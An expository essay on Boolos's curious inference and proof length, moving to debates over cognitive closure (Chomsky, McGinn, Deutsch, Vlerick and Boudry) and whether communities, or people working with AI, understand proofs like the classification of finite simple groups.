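The function grows very fast. Row 1 of the table below goes up in twos. By premise 3, each entry in a later row is the value in the row above at the position given by the previous entry in its own row. So row 2 doubles each time, and each entry in row 3 is 2 to the power of the previous one.

| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
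|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| n = 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| n = 3 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| n = 4 | 2 | 4 | 65,536 | a tower of 65,536 twos |

A tower of four twos, 2 to the power 2 to the power 2 to the power 2, is 65,536. A tower of five has 19,729 digits. The tower in the last cell, f(4, 4), has 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is larger still.

First-order logic, the standard logic of textbooks, lets people talk about all numbers but not about all properties of numbers. A first-order derivation can show that 2 has D, then 3, then 4, but it cannot express "and so on", so it has to continue all the way to f(5, 5). Lemmas shorten the derivation. For example, someone could first prove that D passes from any number to the one 2 above it, then 4 above, then 8 above. But after 300 doublings, each step covers a distance of only about 10⁹⁰, which is tiny compared with f(4, 4). Boolos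 proved that any derivation in a standard first-order system has at least f(4, 4) symbols, and remarked that writing one out is "well beyond the bounds of physical possibility". According to *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026), the lemma that would make the proof short is about all properties, so first-order logic cannot express it.

### What one definition can do

Second-order logic lets people talk about all properties, or equivalently about all collections of things. Under its comprehension principle, any condition someone can write down picks out a collection.

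Most people see at once that D spreads along the numbers as a fall spreads along a row of dominoes. The part that needs proof is that f(5, 5) is somewhere in the row, since in pure logic the symbols could stand for anything. Call a collection inductive if it contains 1 and, whenever it contains a number, also contains the next one. Let N be the collection of things that belong to every inductive collection. N is itself inductive, so it contains 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The proof then takes four steps:

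- By premises 4 and 5, the things with D form an inductive collection. Everything in N therefore has D.
- Row 1 of the table stays inside N, because it starts at 2 and each entry is 2 more than the one before.
- If row n stays inside N, so does row n + 1. It starts at 2, and premise 3 gets each later entry by looking up a member of N in row n.
- The rows that stay inside N therefore form an inductive collection, which must include row 5. So f(5, 5) is in N, and it has D.

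The proof doesn't require calculating f(5, 5), and it works just as well for f(100, 100). Someone who has followed it can tell straight away that changing premise 2 to add 3 each time would make no difference. A reader can follow the argument without picturing a number like f(4, 4), which nobody can do.

Boolos thought his example showed that first-order logic is a poor model of how people recognise that one thing follows from another. Ketland (2005), in *Some more curious inferences*, makes the same point with everyday cases. If 100 people each live in exactly one of 99 houses, at least two of them share a house. Non-mathematicians call inferences like this obvious, but a first-order derivation that refers to people individually instead of using numbers would probably need more than 100 million symbols. People find the inference easy because they have the concept of number and can compare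 100 with 99.

Computers need the right concept as well. In *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (2022), Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues gave Boolos's premises to programs that search for proofs in higher-order logic. The programs could not find the proof on their own, but several discovered the lemmas and finished it when the researchers added definitions of "inductive" and of "f(x, y) is in N". One combined definition was also enough, and with it one program finished in a few milliseconds. The hard part was thinking of the definition, and a person had done that. Newer AI systems can contribute such ideas too, as Claude did with the chains of theta lifts in the Riemann proof.

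### Why no method always finds the concept

Results in logic limit the hope, raised by Boolos's inference, that every unmanageably long proof could be shortened by finding the right definition.

Kurt Gödel noticed in 1936 that moving to a stronger logic makes some proofs enormously shorter. For any function g that a computer can calculate, however fast it grows, there are infinitely many theorems whose shortest proof has length l in the stronger system and length greater than g(l) in the weaker one. This is true even if g(l) is Boolos's f(l, l). Gödel published no proof, and according to an abstract listed on PhilArchive, Samuel Buss gave the first publicly known one in 1994.

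But the stronger system has long proofs of its own. Suppose that in some consistent system with basic arithmetic, a computer could use the length of any statement to calculate a maximum length for its shortest proof, if it had one. The computer could then tell whether the statement was a theorem by trying every possible proof up to that length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can sort theorems from non-theorems. So no computer can calculate such a limit, and some short statements have only immensely long proofs.

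The same reasoning rules out a program that always finds helpful definitions. Definitions only abbreviate, so they don't change which statements are theorems. If a program could supply definitions that always shortened a theorem's proof to less than some calculable length, people could decide whether any statement is a theorem by searching the proofs up to that length.

Gödel's methods also provide examples, such as:

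*This statement has no proof in this system with fewer than a googolplex of symbols.*

If the statement were false, it would have a proof of fewer than a googolplex symbols (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros), and the system would have proved a falsehood. So if the system proves only truths, the statement is true. The system can also prove it, by checking that no string of fewer than a googolplex symbols is a proof of it, but any proof in the system has at least a googolplex symbols. We needed only a few lines to show that the statement is true, because we assumed that the system proves only truths, which the system cannot prove about itself. So even a theorem whose proofs in the system are all this long can be easy to understand if we assume a little more.

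These limits don't settle whether any theorem mathematicians care about lacks a short proof. Nobody has shown that the four-colour theorem does, for instance. The limits apply equally to machines and people, so they give no reason to think that an AI could understand something that humans never could.

### Problems and mysteries

Any student can learn what an inductive collection is, but some philosophers think there are true explanations whose concepts no human could ever form. The linguist Noam Chomsky separates problems, which people could solve in principle, from mysteries, which they cannot solve because of how their minds are built. In *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*, he points out that a rat can learn to run a complicated maze, but nobody can train it to turn right at every prime number, because it doesn't have the concept and can't acquire it. He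 asks whether people are "some kind of angels" who have no such limits.

The argument behind the example is that abilities and limits have the same source. Chomsky (2014) writes in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* that the genes that let people grow arms and legs also prevent them from growing wings. A mind able to develop in any direction would have no particular abilities. He therefore regards the existence of mysteries as a truism about animals, and thinks people should be grateful for it.

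Chomsky believes that science met such a limit in the seventeenth century. Galileo, Descartes and their contemporaries thought they understood something only if they could explain it as a machine whose parts push on each other. Newton's gravity acts across empty space without anything pushing, which Newton himself found absurd. Einstein's general relativity did away with action across empty space in 1915, but it explains gravity by the curvature of spacetime, not by parts that push. According to Chomsky, physicists had by then long been used to Newton's idea, and had lowered their aim from an intelligible world to intelligible theories and forgotten doing so. Heisenberg similarly changed the standard for understanding in 1927.

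Chomsky's comparison with other animals makes it likely that human understanding has limits, but it doesn't help anyone tell whether a given question lies beyond those limits. Unlike rats, people can make up for some of the abilities they lack. People fly without having grown wings, and Chomsky accepts that we can sometimes match the navigation of ants and bees by using instruments.

The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), tries to show that one particular question is out of reach. He defines a mind as cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of that property. He is sure that some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains consciousness, and that nothing miraculous is involved. He then argues that people can never form the concept of P:

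- They can't find it by introspection, which shows them their experiences but not how these depend on the brain.
- They can't perceive it, because the senses present things arranged in space, and no arrangement in space seems able to explain an experience.
- They can't infer it from what they perceive. People arrived at the idea of a molecule, for example, by imagining something like an ordinary object but smaller. To explain physical observations of the brain they need only more physical properties, so they will never be led to P.

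McGinn thinks that a larger brain wouldn't help, as long as its owner formed concepts in the same way.

The inference step is the weakest part of McGinn's argument. It treats observations of the brain and reports of experience as separate bodies of evidence, but scientists can look for a theory that explains why the two go together. Physicists have also formed concepts that resemble nothing they have observed, such as a wave in an eighteen-dimensional space. Even if McGinn is right about consciousness, his argument doesn't apply to proofs. He says that mathematical concepts do not seem tied to either perception or introspection, and he suggests that a mind that formed all its concepts independently of both might be able to solve the problem of consciousness.

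### Deutsch's universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people can understand anything that can be explained. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, includes the central passage. Deutsch is answering the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that our brains may be unable to understand parts of reality, just as a chimpanzee's brain can't understand quantum theory.

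Deutsch argues against Rees that if our brains lack only speed and memory, we can make up for it with computers, as we have long done with pencil and paper. If they lack something else, so that no amount of automation would help, Rees is claiming that part of the world cannot be explained, which Deutsch thinks is no better than believing in the supernatural.

The first option relies on the idea of a universal computer. Turing showed in 1936 that one simple machine can run any program if it has enough time and memory. An old laptop can therefore compute anything a supercomputer can, only more slowly, and so can a person with a pencil and paper. If thinking is a kind of computation, a person could in principle carry out every step in the thoughts of a much more intelligent being.

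But a person can carry out the steps without understanding them. One commenter on LessWrong gives the example of a child in kindergarten, who could learn the few rules for handling true and false that underlie every computer program. The child could then work through a calculation in semiconductor physics, but would not know what it was for and could not rebuild any part they forgot. Similarly, in John Searle's thought experiment, a person answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without thereby understanding Chinese.

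Boolos's inference shows that people can also understand without computing. Another commenter remarks that working out a value of a similar fast-growing function by hand would have little to do with understanding the result. Nobody could calculate f(5, 5), even with a computer, but a page of second-order logic shows why the number has D. The reader needed a concept that extra time and memory would not have supplied.

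Deutsch can reply that he calls people universal *explainers*, which is more than calling them universal computers. But then the analogy with computers no longer supports his conclusion, which depends entirely on the second option. There his charge against Rees seems unfair. McGinn's property P is entirely natural and has an explanation, which another kind of mind might find easy. The claim that humans can't understand that explanation is about a limit of humans, and is no more supernatural than the claim that rats can't understand prime numbers.

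Chomsky objects to Deutsch that "infinite is of course not the same as limitless". People can form infinitely many English sentences, and none of them is Greek. Similarly, an endless supply of new explanations could still leave some out. But English speakers can learn Greek, often from a textbook written in English, which suggests an answer to Chomsky's objection. Rats have no comparable way to learn about prime numbers. People regularly use the concepts they have to acquire ones they lack, as students do when they learn what an inductive collection is. Neither Deutsch nor Chomsky has settled whether people can reach every concept this way.

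### Having a true theory without grasping it

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn conflates two meanings of "understanding". People understand part of the world if they have a connected and accurate set of representations of it, whereas they understand a theory if it makes intuitive sense to them. A mind that can never produce the true theory is representationally closed, while one that can produce it but never grasp it intuitively is only psychologically closed.

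People can have either sort of understanding without the other. Medieval astronomers understood Ptolemy's theory well, although it was false. Quantum superposition, where a particle seems to be in two places at once, may be the reverse case. Perhaps nobody will ever find it intuitive, but physicists can still use Schrödinger's equation to describe the particle's behaviour accurately.

Vlerick and Boudry point out that McGinn's evidence is mostly his own bewilderment. He finds the link between brain and mind eerie and can't imagine what would make it less so. At most this shows psychological closure. Someone might one day write down the true theory of consciousness, test it and use it, while everybody still found it baffling.

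The distinction is useful, but Vlerick and Boudry are too quick to dismiss McGinn. McGinn's argument about inference concerns which concepts people can form, and without the concept of P nobody could write the theory down. Answering it requires showing that people can form concepts in more ways than he allows. Vlerick and Boudry admit they have not shown that the human mind can grasp everything.

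Many of the difficult cases also fall between their two senses of understanding. The 17 million lines of Lean accurately represent a true theorem and its proof, but storing them on a disk gives nobody an understanding of the proof. A physicist who uses Schrödinger's equation can choose a model for a new atom, notice when an answer looks wrong and explain why atoms don't collapse, all without feeling that superposition makes sense. On the ability account this is understanding, and it requires more than an accurate representation but not the feeling that everything has clicked.

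### Pencils, notation and other people

In *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, Vlerick (2014) objects that people who argue from the limits of the brain confuse what a mind can do unaided with what it can do with help. Few people can multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, but most can do it on paper.

Notation helps people reason about things as well as record them. The words "a tower of 65,536 twos" let a reader compare f(4, 4) with other numbers, although nobody could write out its digits. This is a useful example of Leibniz's symbolic thinking. Definitions help in a similar way, because once a reader knows that N is inductive, they can use that fact without going back over the reasons.

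However, it matters whether the result returns to the person's head. Einstein reportedly said that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was. A LessWrong commenter replies that the important points on Einstein's paper went back into his head, where he could reason further with them. Someone who runs a vast program by hand gets nothing like this back. The commenter accepts that a person whose brain was gradually extended with better hardware might come to understand anything, but doubts that this later self could explain it to the present one.

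### Whether a community can understand what no member does

Collaboration also extends a mind, and mathematicians relied on it heavily to classify the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. According to Groupprops' *Classification of finite simple groups*, every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The proof of this theorem fills more than 10,000 journal pages written by many authors. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell (2023), in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, call it the most famous modern collaborative proof and examine it as a case of knowledge that a group of people may have.

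Whether the mathematical community also understands the proof depends on what the community can do. Daniel Gorenstein, who led the effort, announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but it turned out to have a serious gap in one large case, the quasithin groups. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with about 1,200 pages. A community that can find and repair such a large gap in its own proof has one of the abilities that Avigad counts as understanding, even if none of its members could have written the whole proof.

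A community of experts understands an explanation when its members have all the pieces between them and know which questions to pass on, and to whom. If one mathematician knows why A implies B and another knows why B implies C, but they have never met or read each other's work, nobody can explain why A implies C, and it would be odd to say that the pair understands it. If they are colleagues who know what the other works on, anyone who asks either of them can get a full answer.

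Sharing out a proof works best if it can be divided at simple statements. The second mathematician can accept B without knowing why it is true, just as Avigad's mechanic can forget how a finished module works inside. The classification divides fairly well by types of group. The Riemann proof may be harder to share out, because so many of its steps join different fields. Somebody also has to know how the parts fit together. Otherwise the community could defend every step of the argument and still be unable to answer Poincaré's question of why the steps come in that order.

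A critic might say that only the individual members understand anything, and that "the community understands" is just shorthand for this. This makes little difference to the classification, because the abilities are human either way. It matters more when some of the members are machines. If a group's abilities are what count, then a mathematician together with an AI may understand a proof that the mathematician alone could not explain, and Deutsch would be right that people can understand anything with enough help from computers. But if the AI is doing all the explaining, adapting and repairing, it is misleading to call the result human understanding. One way to find out whether it is doing all of this is to ask the people to answer a new question about the proof without the AI.
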